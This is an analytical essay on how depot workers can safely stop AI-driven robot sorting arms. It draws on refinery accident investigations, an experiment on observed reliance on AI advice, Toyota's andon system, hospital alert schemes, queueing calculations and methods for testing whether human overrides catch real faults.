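That is more than twelve times the depot's threshold. If nobody can trace the damage to the worker, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and no risk is high enough to give them a reason to stop the system. Most people also care about doing the job well, so real workers stop more often than this calculation predicts, but the depot is relying on their conscience to outweigh its bonus scheme.

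Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can speak up without being humiliated or punished. It is a characteristic of the team more than of the individual, so the same worker may stop a robot arm freely under one shift lead but hardly ever under another.

### Two hours beside a leaking pipe

Experienced people in much greater danger faced similar pressures before the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. CSB investigators found that the pipe ruptured two hours after staff discovered the leak, which was enough time for an emergency shutdown. Staff realised early on that they couldn't isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so they could either clamp it while the unit ran or shut the unit down. Firefighters began pulling off the pipe's insulation to find the leak. Vapour escaped and a flash fire broke out, but the group carried on.

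One employee who favoured a shutdown told investigators, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether they should stop and rethink the job, but a manager answered that this was an emergency and the work had to be done immediately. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee dropped the matter: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

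The first employee deferred to rank, and the second feared blame and didn't want to argue with the whole group. Several firefighters also thought the liquid in the pipe was at about 130°F, when it was close to 640°F, and might have been bolder had they known. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the CSB.

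Workers at the refinery had successfully stopped work before, such as when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in unsafe weather. Each of those stops interrupted one job, but shutting down a crude oil unit is a far bigger decision, and this time senior people who had already chosen to continue were present. The same could happen at the depot, where workers might readily reject a torn label but hesitate to press the emergency stop while the shift lead is watching.

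If workers have the right to stop a job but don't use it, managers can also blame them when something goes wrong. After a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in 1999, managers said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) replied that stop-work authority is less effective than planning the job well. To stop a job, a worker may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions while idle contractors and equipment are costing the company money.

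Chevron disputed the CSB's account of its safety culture. It agreed with several of the findings, Insurance Journal (2015) reported, but said that its own surveys showed employees and contractors felt supported. The refinery surveys that the CSB analysed are less reassuring. In 2008, 95% of 389 operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, and 68% said they actually would. They also described how people at the refinery felt about stopping unsafe work:

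| Operators' and mechanics' answer | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| It could get you in trouble | 7% | 12% |
| It's probably best to tell a supervisor first | 26% | 24% |
| People do it and know it might slow the job | 25% | 25% |
| People do it and know they will be backed up | 42% | 39% |

The last row is probably the most important. Two years before the fire, about six in ten respondents did not choose the answer that people could count on support. The rise from 7% to 12% is also unlikely to be due to chance. The CSB reports that the share who would stop anyone's unsafe work also fell among managers and engineers, from 77% to 64%, and calls the decline statistically significant. But the 2008 survey included only 47 managers and engineers, and an ordinary comparison of the two surveys' results for this group doesn't rule out chance.

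These answers describe what people believe they would do, and their actual behaviour may be worse. The oil and gas workers mentioned earlier, who let most unsafe acts pass, also doubted that they could stop such acts effectively. That reason does carry over to robots. If the shift lead restarts the arm within a minute without looking at it, the worker will soon conclude that stopping it achieves nothing.

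New workers probably find it hardest to stop a system. Eric Bertolet, safety manager at the contractor TOPCOR, told the human resources association SHRM that people hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that everyone has always done it this way (*Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense*, 2015). Robots make this worse in one respect, because a newcomer can't tell whether an odd movement is a fault or normal for the arm.

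### How being watched changes people's choices

The people who could cause trouble for workers were present at the refinery, but a log can have a similar effect at the depot when nobody is there. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested how people behave when an evaluator can see whether they followed an AI system.

He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each picture, they chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any of the workers were alone. An HR specialist would score everyone, and 30% would be offered a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched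 to the AI's answer.

Workers switched their answers to follow the AI's advice on 30.5% of pictures when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Those under observation spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate. They were also no better at judging which advice to reject. When Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random, accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount.

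The workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task, with the same AI. They still expected to lose points for relying on it, and other workers would have deducted them. Almog later asked 93 of the rehired workers to score other people's records, with a payment that depended on picking accurate partners. On average, they added 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and deducted 0.36 for each percentage point of switching.

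Almog's model explains why this lowers accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less sure of their own answer than the AI's 85%. If switching costs points, the cut-off becomes

$$\text{cut-off} = \kappa - \lambda$$

where κ is the AI's accuracy and λ is the penalty for one more switch, divided by the reward for one more correct answer. With the rehired workers' scores, λ is 0.36 and the cut-off is 49%. A worker who is 60% sure would therefore keep their own answer and reject one that is right 85% of the time.

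If the evaluator instead rewards switching, λ is negative. At −0.10 the cut-off rises to 95%, so someone who is 90% sure of the right answer gives it up for a recommendation that is less likely to be correct. The model predicts lower accuracy whether λ is positive or negative, but the experiment tested only the positive case.

A depot manager is more likely to dislike overrides than reliance on the arm, so a log of stops would probably push workers the other way, towards letting the arm carry on. This is an inference from the model. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that people follow a system more or less often depending on what they think an observer wants to see, even when this makes their work worse. The effect could be quite different in size at a robot arm, because Almog's workers were at home, with no danger, moving belt or waiting colleagues. Like agency staff, though,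 they were competing for their next contract.

Half of the workers under observation were also told, as reassurance, that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they behaved just like the other observed workers. Some said afterwards that this had only raised the specialist's expectations. The message did not promise that switching would have no consequences, so the experiment can't show whether such a promise would work.

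### A safety chief's dismissal

Higher rank may not make it easier to object. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he accuses the company of dismissing several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

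In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron reports Gruendel's allegation that he warned Figure AI's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and his allegations are false. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the case, quotes a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". The company could use that post against him, although people who want to keep a job seldom criticise their employer in public.

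These are one side's claims, and a senior engineer's lawsuit doesn't show how often robot makers punish frontline workers. But colleagues who see a critic leave usually can't tell whether the employer's explanation is true, and the cautious ones will assume it isn't. Dismissing someone soon after a safety complaint therefore discourages others from complaining, even if the dismissal was justified. If someone outside the management chain reviewed the decision before it took effect, colleagues would have a better reason to believe the employer's explanation.

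### Agreeing in advance when to stop

The CSB's main remedy was to make shutdowns depend less on workers' courage. After the fire, Chevron introduced a procedure for leaks. Staff now have to clear the area of anyone who isn't needed, and operators, engineers and inspectors meet somewhere safe to answer a checklist on matters such as the likely cause, the temperature and whether the leak is toxic. The procedure also lists situations in which the unit has to shut down. According to the CSB, a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown, so nobody would have to argue for one.

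The depot could post a similar list, signed by the site manager, beside the arm. Workers would have to stop the arm if a box from the fragile line tilts, smoke comes from the gripper, or the same fault occurs three times in ten minutes. A worker who stopped it for a listed reason wouldn't be challenging the shift lead's judgement, and a shift lead who objected would be disputing the site manager's rules.

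A list of reasons to stop is easy to write, but nobody can foresee every fault, and a worker may decide not to stop the system because a problem isn't listed. The last line should allow a stop for anything else that worries the worker. The list also has to be short, because someone with three seconds to act can remember perhaps five items.

### Taking stopped time out of the target

The 950-parcel target punishes the line for every stop. The depot could instead reduce the target in proportion to the time lost:

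$$\text{adjusted target} = 950 \times \frac{480 - \text{minutes stopped}}{480}$$

In a 480-minute shift with nine three-minute stops, the target falls to about 897 parcels. The line sorts about 944, so everyone gets the bonus. Under the old rule, the ninth stop would have cost them all 30 euros.

The employer pays 180 euros in bonuses for a shift that missed the original target. That is worth it if one of the nine stops saved a 2,000-euro load, but not if all nine only prevented torn labels.

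Adjusting targets for stops also lets workers rest without falling behind, so a tired crew may stop a system just to get a break. More frequent breaks would address this better than a penalty for stopping. The shift lead's target needs the same adjustment. Otherwise the lead still has a reason to discourage stops, and could give worse assignments to workers who make them.

### Keeping the log away from the line manager

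In Almog's experiment, the workers who did better also had an evaluator who saw their results, but the evaluator couldn't see how often they had followed the AI. Almog suggests that organisations might make individual choices less visible. A depot can do this through its access settings, whether or not a law restricts override data.

Different people at the depot need different parts of the record. The engineers who maintain the model need the time, video and parcel type for every stop, but not the worker's name. The site manager needs combined monthly totals for all the arms. The shift lead sees many stops in person, but doesn't need a ranking of staff by stops per shift.

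Only one worker stands at each arm, so even with names removed from the log, anyone with the rota can work out who made the stop at arm 3 on Tuesday night. The depot would have to keep the rota and the log in separate systems and record who opens both.

If the log hides workers' names, no one will notice when a worker never stops the arm. That worker may be missing faults because nobody explained the confidence signal to them. A trainer outside the management chain could see individual records and offer practice, provided nothing from those sessions reaches the worker's appraisal.

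The total number of stops is also easy to misread, because it goes up when workers become less afraid to stop the system. Bertolet told SHRM that an employer who sees frequent use of stop-work authority has bigger safety problems to deal with, which may also be right. Comparing stops with the damage that customers report helps to distinguish the two explanations. If stops rise and damage falls, workers were probably letting faults through before. If both rise, the arm is probably getting worse. In either case, a manager who demands fewer stops will get them, but the lower number won't show whether the arm has improved.

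### Thanking people for false stops

Bertolet recommends that the people affected by a stop thank whoever made it, even when everyone later agrees that the work had been safe. This matters most where the threshold for stopping is low. A shift lead who says "well done" only after a real fault would respond to most of the depot's justified stops with silence or criticism.

When a worker stops a robot, the thanks have to come from the person whose schedule suffered, preferably in front of the colleagues who had to wait. Managers should not add a prize. Paying 5 euros for each stop would give workers a reason to halt picks that were going well, and paying only for correct stops would give them a reason to wait until they were sure.

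If a worker still thinks the job is unsafe, Bertolet also advises moving them to other work without retribution. That protects the person who objected, but someone else then has to take over at the arm. The shift lead should tell the replacement what the first worker was worried about, so they can decide for themselves whether the job is safe.

His advice comes from one contractor's practice. The article has no figures on whether it leads to more justified stops, but the advice is easy enough to try without them.

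### Separating honest mistakes from recklessness

Workers also need to know what will happen when they get it wrong. Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for rules that tie the employer's response to how a person behaved, and not to how much damage followed. At the depot, such rules might look like this:

| Behaviour | Example at the sorting arm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A worker stops the arm for a box that only looked loose, or misses one that really was | No discipline, and a check of whether the screen or the training misled them |
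| Risky habit | The whole shift props a safety gate open because it saves time | Coaching, and a change to whatever makes the shortcut attractive |
| Recklessness | A worker restarts the arm knowing that a colleague is reaching into it | Discipline |
| Deliberate misuse | A worker stops the arm to cost a rival their bonus | Discipline |

Suppose two workers misjudge identical boxes. One box lands on the floor and the other breaks a driver's foot. These rules treat both workers the same because they made the same mistake. The driver may find that hard to accept, but punishing only the unlucky worker wouldn't help the next worker judge boxes any better, and it would give everyone a reason to hide near misses.

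The hard cases fall between the second and third rows. It helps to ask whether a colleague with the same training and the same few seconds to act might well have done the same. If so, the problem probably lies in the job rather than the person. The shift lead shouldn't answer this alone, since their own decisions may be part of the explanation. A small panel with a member chosen by the workers takes longer but is easier to trust.

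These rules could also bring missed stops to light. When a worker sees a bag sag and doesn't stop the robot, the log shows an ordinary pick. The depot learns about the hesitation only if the worker admits to it, and few people will do so if they could lose their job. It would help if the employer waived discipline for honest errors that workers report within, say, three days. The employer has to waive the penalty altogether, because a promise not to use the report as evidence gives little protection if a manager can then find the same event on video. Someone who expects to be caught might report first to escape punishment, so the immunity should not cover recklessness or deliberate misuse.

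### Whether protection invites abuse

Employers may object that workers who can stop a machine without consequences will do it to rest, to settle scores or to pressure management in a pay dispute. Some workers probably will. The surveys above show workers stopping machines too rarely, but they come from workplaces where many feared trouble, so they can't show how people would behave without that fear.

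As a rough calculation, if better protection raises the share of stoppable faults that workers act on from 50% to 90%, they catch about 6.5 more faults per arm each shift. If a fault costs 100 euros and a stop costs 40, that saves about 390 euros after paying for the stops. Honest false stops will also increase. If they grow in the same proportion, from 10 to 18 a shift, the extra stops cost 320 euros, leaving a gain of about 70 euros. If one worker in 20 also abuses the rule and makes ten pointless stops every shift, that costs an average of 20 euros per arm, and the gain falls to about 50 euros.

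In this example, honest false stops cost sixteen times as much as abuse. An employer who wants to limit the expense should start with a better confidence signal and cheaper ways to pause, which reduce honest false stops without making workers afraid to stop the system. The margin is thin. If the average fault cost only 80 euros, the protection would lose money even without any abuse, unless it also prevented injuries, which this calculation leaves out.

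The proposed protection isn't unconditional either, since just-culture rules still let employers discipline workers for deliberate misuse. A high number of stops is poor evidence of misuse, because a nervous beginner can stop the system as often as a saboteur. Stops that always come five minutes before a break, or a message announcing a plan to slow the line, are much better evidence. If managers investigate everyone above a certain number of stops, workers will soon learn the limit and stay below it.

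## What happens after a worker stops the system

Pressing the stop button halts the robot arm within about a second. Who responds and what they do then affect whether the same fault returns an hour later, and whether the worker bothers to press the button again if it does.

### Seven steps and their owners

After an ordinary parcel fault, such as a torn label, the depot worker taps a reason on the screen, clears the parcel and restarts the arm. The full procedure is for stops where someone might have been hurt and for movements that nobody at the arm can explain. Reasonable limits for the depot might be:

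| Step | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Make people safe | The worker who pressed the button, with anyone nearby | Immediately |
| Preserve the arm's state and logs | The control system, automatically | Within a second, and before anyone presses reset |
| Summon help | The control system calls a responder named on the rota | One minute to acknowledge, three to arrive |
| Classify the problem | The responder, together with the worker | Ten minutes after arriving, then the engineer takes over |
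| Decide on restart | The shift lead, after hearing the worker | 15 minutes after the stop, otherwise the arm stays off |
| Record the event | The responder | Before the shift ends |
| Report back to the worker | The responder at first, the engineer once the cause is known | The same shift, then within a week |

Safety comes before preserving evidence. If the arm has pinned a colleague, whoever is nearest should free them, even if that destroys the best evidence of the cause. If nobody is in danger, someone should photograph the arm before anybody touches it, because people tend to pull out the parcel and press reset straight away. The logging computer needs its own power supply so that an emergency stop doesn't switch it off along with the motors.

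The responder classifies the stop by asking whether what happened could have hurt someone, whether anybody understands it, and whether it is likely to happen again soon. The record should take about a minute to fill in, or people will put it off.

The worker should get a response before going home, even if it is only that the engineer has the recording and will answer by Friday. Aspen Digital's *Reduce the Risks of Automated Systems*, a set of recommendations for manufacturers, advises employers to give workers regular summaries of their feedback and explain which feedback the employer can't act on. An agency worker may no longer work there by Friday, so the depot should also post the answer beside the arm.

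### How Toyota answers a call

Pulling Toyota's andon cord calls for help, but the line halts only if the problem outlasts the current work cycle. That gives the team leader about 5 to 30 seconds to solve it, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). A leader who solves it pulls the cord again to cancel the stop. Otherwise the line halts when workers are between tasks, so nobody has to leave a job half done.

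Even then, only one segment of the line stops. Small buffers, which hold at most about ten minutes of work in total, keep the next segment supplied. An alarm signals the restart because everyone has to resume work in sync.

*Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) describes Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, where a worker installs a car seat every 55 seconds. When the worker calls for help, one designated helper has to respond and solve the problem within that time. A helper who can't calls their own designated helper, and in some plants three to five such links connect workers to the plant manager. Toyota's workers have to call at once, whereas many managers elsewhere encourage workers to try fixing a problem themselves first. Spear and Bowen warn that evidence of the cause may be gone by the time those workers call.

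This speed requires staff who sometimes look idle. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports roughly one team leader for every eight workers. On that visit, workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. Lean Blog also reports that Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book on Toyota's management methods, warned against giving team leaders production work whenever no lamp is lit, because the next worker who calls then has to wait. In quiet periods, leaders should investigate the causes of earlier calls.

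Ford had a similar cord by 1931. If a stop lasted more than two minutes, the control room sent a mechanic, and it logged where the line had stopped and for how long. But in 2007, the BBC reported that workers at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord about twice a week, compared with about 2,000 times a week at Georgetown. These counts don't adjust for differences between the plants, but no plausible difference in size explains a thousandfold gap. Ford had created a team-leader role to answer the calls. According to Lean Blog, the Toyota specialist Jeff Liker said Ford's finance department then told the plant it might lose the role unless it proved its value, though this is one person's account.

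Toyota's delay is too long for an emergency, but the depot can use the same principle for a pause. The call goes out while the arm finishes its movement, so the responder is on the way before the worker has finished looking. A buffer of ten sorted parcels would also keep the next station busy for nearly five minutes.

### A hospital that copied the cord

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the idea in 2002 after its executives visited Toyota. Staff must halt any activity that could cause a patient further harm, then report it by hotline or online. Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* reports that five safety specialists share the hotline, with at least one available at any hour. For a red alert, the most serious kind, a senior executive goes to the scene, and the hospital must resolve the alert within 24 hours. It must resolve an orange alert within 72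 hours and a yellow one within a week.

About 1% of alerts are red, 8% orange and the rest yellow, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter on the scheme's history. At first the hospital accepted only "significant" events, but staff and executives spent so long debating what counted that they delayed repairs. In February 2005 it began to accept every safety concern, even one about an out-of-date tuna sandwich. A depot should likewise respond to a call before debating its category.

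Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that staff were raising an average of 879 alerts a month by late 2014. If the earlier shares still held, about nine of those were red. In 2015 the hospital gave staff a way to track what happened to their alerts, because they had asked for one. Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, though part of the fall may be because the hospital also began to apologise and compensate patients early. These figures come from the hospital's own institute. After 11 years, a fifth of respondents to the hospital's 2013 survey still didn't agree that staff speak up freely about risks to patients.

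The scheme also failed in its early years. In 2004, a patient named Mary McClinton died after a technician filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of contrast dye. Both liquids were clear and stood in open bowls on the same table. Some people had seen the arrangement beforehand and wondered whether it was safe, but took it no further. The hospital then switched to antiseptic on swab sticks, which nobody can draw into a syringe. A fix like that is more effective than a reminder to be careful, and the depot should look for similar ones.

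Ordinary incident reporting can be much slower. *Translating concerns into action*, an evaluation of a safety scheme on medical wards, found that even simple problems logged in the hospital's reporting system went unreviewed for many weeks. Managers did little about incidents that had caused no harm, and staff had come to see common problems as normal.

### Why the wait grows so quickly

Suppose one responder at the depot needs an average of 4 minutes per stop. If calls arrive at random, the average wait before the responder starts on a new one is

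$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 4 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{calls per hour} \times 4}{60}$$

Here ρ is the share of time the responder is busy. The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the average number of calls ahead of a new caller, including the one the responder is working on, and each takes another 4 minutes on average.

| Calls per hour | Responder busy | Calls ahead | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
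| 3 | 20% | 0.25 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 40% | 0.67 | 2.7 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 4 | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 14 | 56 minutes |

Doubling the calls from 6 to 12 an hour makes the wait six times as long, because the responder's free time falls from 60% to 20%, leaving little time to clear a backlog. At 15 calls an hour, the responder has no free time and the queue keeps growing.

The formula assumes exponentially distributed handling times, meaning that most stops are quick, a few are long, and the time already spent on one doesn't help predict how much is left. If every stop took exactly 4 minutes, the 16-minute wait would halve. Handing difficult cases to the engineer after ten minutes shortens the wait for everyone else because it limits the longest handling times. Real stops also come in clusters, such as when a lamp fails above several arms, which makes waits longer. But a halted arm can't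 generate another call, so a depot with only a few arms will have shorter queues than the formula predicts.

At 12 calls an hour, adding a second responder cuts the average wait from 16 minutes to about 46 seconds if whoever is free takes the next call, but only to 2.7 minutes if each responder covers half the arms. Toyota nevertheless assigns one helper to each worker because, as Spear and Bowen put it, "when something is everyone's problem it becomes no one's problem". The depot can combine the two approaches by naming one responder for each arm and having the control system call the other if the first doesn't acknowledge the call within a minute.

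A long wait raises the threshold for stopping, as a slow restart does. At 40 euros for three minutes, a 20-minute stop (16 minutes of waiting and 4 of handling) costs about 267 euros. The chance of losing a 2,000-euro load must then be about 13% to justify stopping, compared with 2% for a three-minute stop. The worker also has to spend those 20 minutes among idle colleagues, and will remember that when deciding whether to stop the system again.

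A manager may not notice that workers are giving up on calls. If they give up on half, the rate falls from 12 an hour to 6 and the wait drops to 2.7 minutes. The manager sees prompt answers and a responder who is free 60% of the time, and may give that person parcels to load. The faults that workers let through don't appear in these figures. Research offers little help in estimating how fast workers give up. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works, and only 11 of them followed people and AI beyond a single episode.

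### When the worker objects to a restart

Suppose the arm swings out towards the worker for no obvious reason. The responder finds nothing wrong and the shift lead wants to restart, but the worker thinks it will happen again.

One safeguard against wrongly clearing a faulty arm is a second opinion from someone outside the production line. If the shift lead and an engineer would each wrongly clear 30% of faulty arms, and they judge independently, both would clear only 9%. An engineer who hears the shift lead's conclusion first, or who is responsible for meeting the same parcel target, will make more of the same mistakes, and the figure will move back towards 30%. The engineer should therefore watch the recording and talk to the worker before hearing what the shift lead thinks. On a night shift, the engineer may have to do this by video. Fifteen minutes of waiting costs the depot about 200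 euros.

At Virginia Mason, a nurse saw that a patient hadn't had two tests that the protocol required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to start anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who agreed with her, and when the doctor then shouted at her, the hospital removed him from duty while it investigated. The written protocol made that dispute easy to settle, but there is no protocol for a robot's unexplained swing. The hospital's early rule for dismissing alerts would apply to both cases. Any employee could raise an alert, but the executive in charge could dismiss it only with the agreement of the head of quality, and sometimes of the chief executive too.

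A safety representative's veto gives the worker more protection, because it doesn't depend on persuading a manager. In Sweden, a safety representative can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health if the employer doesn't remedy it at once. The halt lasts until the Work Environment Authority decides. But a representative may know little about robots and may not be on site at night. Employers will also worry about vetoes during pay disputes, which is a good reason for an outside body to decide quickly.

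Restarting at reduced speed is better treated as a test than as a compromise. At 250 mm/s, people have more time to react and the arm hits with less force. But a box that slips only when the arm accelerates sharply won't slip at that speed, so a slow run without problems doesn't show that full speed is safe. Slowing the arm also doesn't fix problems unrelated to speed, such as a wrong cart.

A workable rule for the depot would keep the arm off after any possible danger to a person until the engineer gives a second opinion. If the worker still objects, the safety representative could extend the halt until an outside expert or the regulator decides. The first run afterwards would be slow, with a load of no value and nobody within the arm's reach. If only parcels are at risk, the shift lead could restart the arm at once and record the worker's objection.

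### Routes around the line manager

Sometimes the line manager is the problem, for example because they keep restarting the arm without looking at it. Aspen Digital recommends several channels for feedback besides the manager and the human resources department. Each suits a different kind of trouble:

| Route | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting line | Spot a pattern across shifts without revealing who reported it | It usually can't order a halt, and details of a stop may identify the worker |
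| Union or safety committee | Demand records, negotiate changes and support a worker in a dispute | It may meet only every few months |
| Vendor | Repair the model and warn other customers who have the same one | It can't protect the worker, and it may prefer to blame the depot's equipment |
| Regulator | Inspect, order changes and penalise the employer | It may take days or weeks to arrive |

A confidential reporting line works best if the people who run it have no power over the reporter's job. In American aviation, crews can send safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. For a more serious dispute, US workers can ask OSHA to inspect their workplace and keep their names from the employer.

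The employer should post all the phone numbers beside the robot arm and say what each is for, because a worker who has just argued with the shift lead won't look for them on the intranet.

### When the law requires a report

Most stops don't have to be reported to any authority, because reporting duties generally depend on harm. In the United States, employers must tell OSHA about a work-related death within 8 hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. British employers must report deaths, specified injuries, injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days, and listed near misses, such as the collapse of lifting equipment. The EU's framework directive on safety at work requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days, and national law sets the details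 of reporting.

The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident" to the national authority once it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a quick model update after an accident could break the law.

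These duties will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, and even then they will not cover many sorting arms. If the depot's arm crushed a hand, the employer would probably have to report it only under ordinary safety law. The employer would usually not have to tell anyone outside the depot if a worker stopped the arm just in time, so its own record of the near miss may be the only one.

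### Finding out what failed

The people who maintain the model need more than a note that the arm "acted strangely". For each stop, the control system should save:

- video from a minute before the stop to half a minute after it, with the original camera pictures
- the picks the model considered, their scores, the one it chose and the confidence it displayed
- the version numbers of the model and the other software
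- the movement the controller ordered, the movement the joints made, and the vacuum pressure
- readings from the floor scanner, scale and light sensor
- the reason the worker gave, without the worker's name

All the clocks have to be synchronised. If the camera's clock is half a second off, an arm moving at 1 m/s appears half a metre from its true position.

A wrong pick can come from the model, from a sensor or from the fixtures, meaning the mounts, cups and other hardware around it. Some simple tests separate them:

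| Test | What a bad result points to |
|---|---|
| Compare the ordered movement with the actual one | A motor, brake or joint |
| Place a box of known size and weight on a marked spot | The camera, the scale or its mounting |
| Press the suction cups against a flat plate and read the vacuum | A cup, hose or pump |
| Run the saved picture through the same model version again | The model, if the picture is sound and the choice is still bad |
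| Compare arms that use the same model | Local equipment if one arm is worse, the model if all get worse after an update |

If one arm makes 12 double picks in a shift while four others average three each, the engineer should check its suction cups and camera before looking for a fault in the model. Some faults have two causes. If someone knocks the camera out of position and the model then picks badly, straightening the camera fixes the immediate problem, but the engineer should still tell the maintainers, because the system should have withheld its confidence figure.

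Stops can also mislead the people who retrain the model, because nobody knows whether a stopped pick would have succeeded. If they label every stopped pick a failure, the model may learn to avoid boxes that only looked loose, but if they label every "no fault found" a success, it may learn to repeat picks that would have failed if the worker hadn't stepped in. The safest label is "unknown", unless someone has tested the grip afterwards. Stop records also leave out the faults that nobody stopped, so the maintainers need data on those too, such as parcels that customers return.

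The maintainers often work for the vendor. Aspen Digital suggests asking before buying whether the customer may fix faults itself and how quickly the vendor will respond when a line goes down. The depot should put both answers in the contract, along with a deadline for the vendor to explain any stop that the site's own engineer can't.

### When repeated stops should take the arm out of service

The depot should base this decision on confirmed faults rather than stops, because the number of stops also depends on how willing workers are to stop the arm. The arm averages 20 faults a shift, and at that rate chance alone would produce 35 or more in about one shift in 670. A shift with that many faults is a strong reason to withdraw the arm until somebody finds the cause.

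Waiting for the end of a shift would let too many faults through, so the depot also needs a faster signal, such as the same fault three times in ten minutes. A fault that normally occurs five times a shift will do this by chance in about one shift in 40, so a depot with five arms would get a false alarm about once every eight shifts. The signal should therefore call the responder, and lead to withdrawal only if the fault comes back after the repair.

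If the arm moves towards a person and nobody can explain why, or if pressing the button fails to halt it, that single event is enough to withdraw the arm without waiting for statistics. Before the arm returns to service, the engineers should run the saved pictures from those stops through the repaired system and show the results to the workers who pressed the button.

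## Testing whether the arrangement works

The depot now has a stop button, a tested screen, a written agreement and a rota of responders. Its manager can easily count how often workers override the arm, but needs other figures to learn whether they override the right picks.

### Two sites with the same override rate

Suppose two depots use the same model of robot arm. In one shift, each arm makes 1,000 picks, 20 of them faulty, and workers at each depot override 50 picks.

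| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Faults stopped | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| False stops | 32 of 980 | 45 of 980 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 25% |
| False-stop rate | 3.3% | 4.6% |

The last two rows use these definitions:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{faults stopped}}{\text{all faults}}, \qquad \text{false-stop rate} = \frac{\text{good picks stopped}}{\text{all good picks}}$$

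At a third depot, site C, workers override only 11 picks, 10 of which are faulty. The hit rate is 50%, so half the faulty picks go through, though the manager may be pleased with the low override rate.

Both rates come from signal detection theory, which sorts decisions into four outcomes: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport security, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as the same kind of task. The theory also offers a way to separate how well people tell good picks from bad ones and how readily they stop:

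$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-stop rate})$$

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is about 3.1 at site A, 1.0 at site B and 3.1 at site C. Workers at site C seem to recognise faults as well as those at site A but stop the robot only when they are nearly certain, so they probably need better protection. Workers at site B need a better signal or more training. These conclusions are tentative because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a single extra false stop at site C would lower its result to 2.9.

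The stop log alone can't supply these figures, because it omits the missed faults.

Watching workers, or asking them how confident they feel, is a poor way to test whether the arrangement works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

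### Planting faults safely

A depot can measure the hit rate by planting faults itself. Airports already test screeners this way with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the software measures screeners' performance and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) similarly suggests testing people who review automated decisions through "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, to check that their input is meaningful.

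A picture of a gun can't hurt anyone, but a planted box can fall on someone's foot. A depot should therefore follow a few rules:

- Plant the fault in the parcel and leave the model and the safety system alone. Two envelopes stuck together, a sagging bag or a label that contradicts the parcel's database entry will do.
- Assume that the worker will miss it. The contents should be light and worthless, nobody should be able to get under the load, and someone should collect the parcel before the lorry leaves.
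- Practise the emergency stop separately, in an announced exercise with a stuffed sleeve.
- Let the safety representative approve the list of faults, and have an observer who knows the plan stand by to halt the arm.

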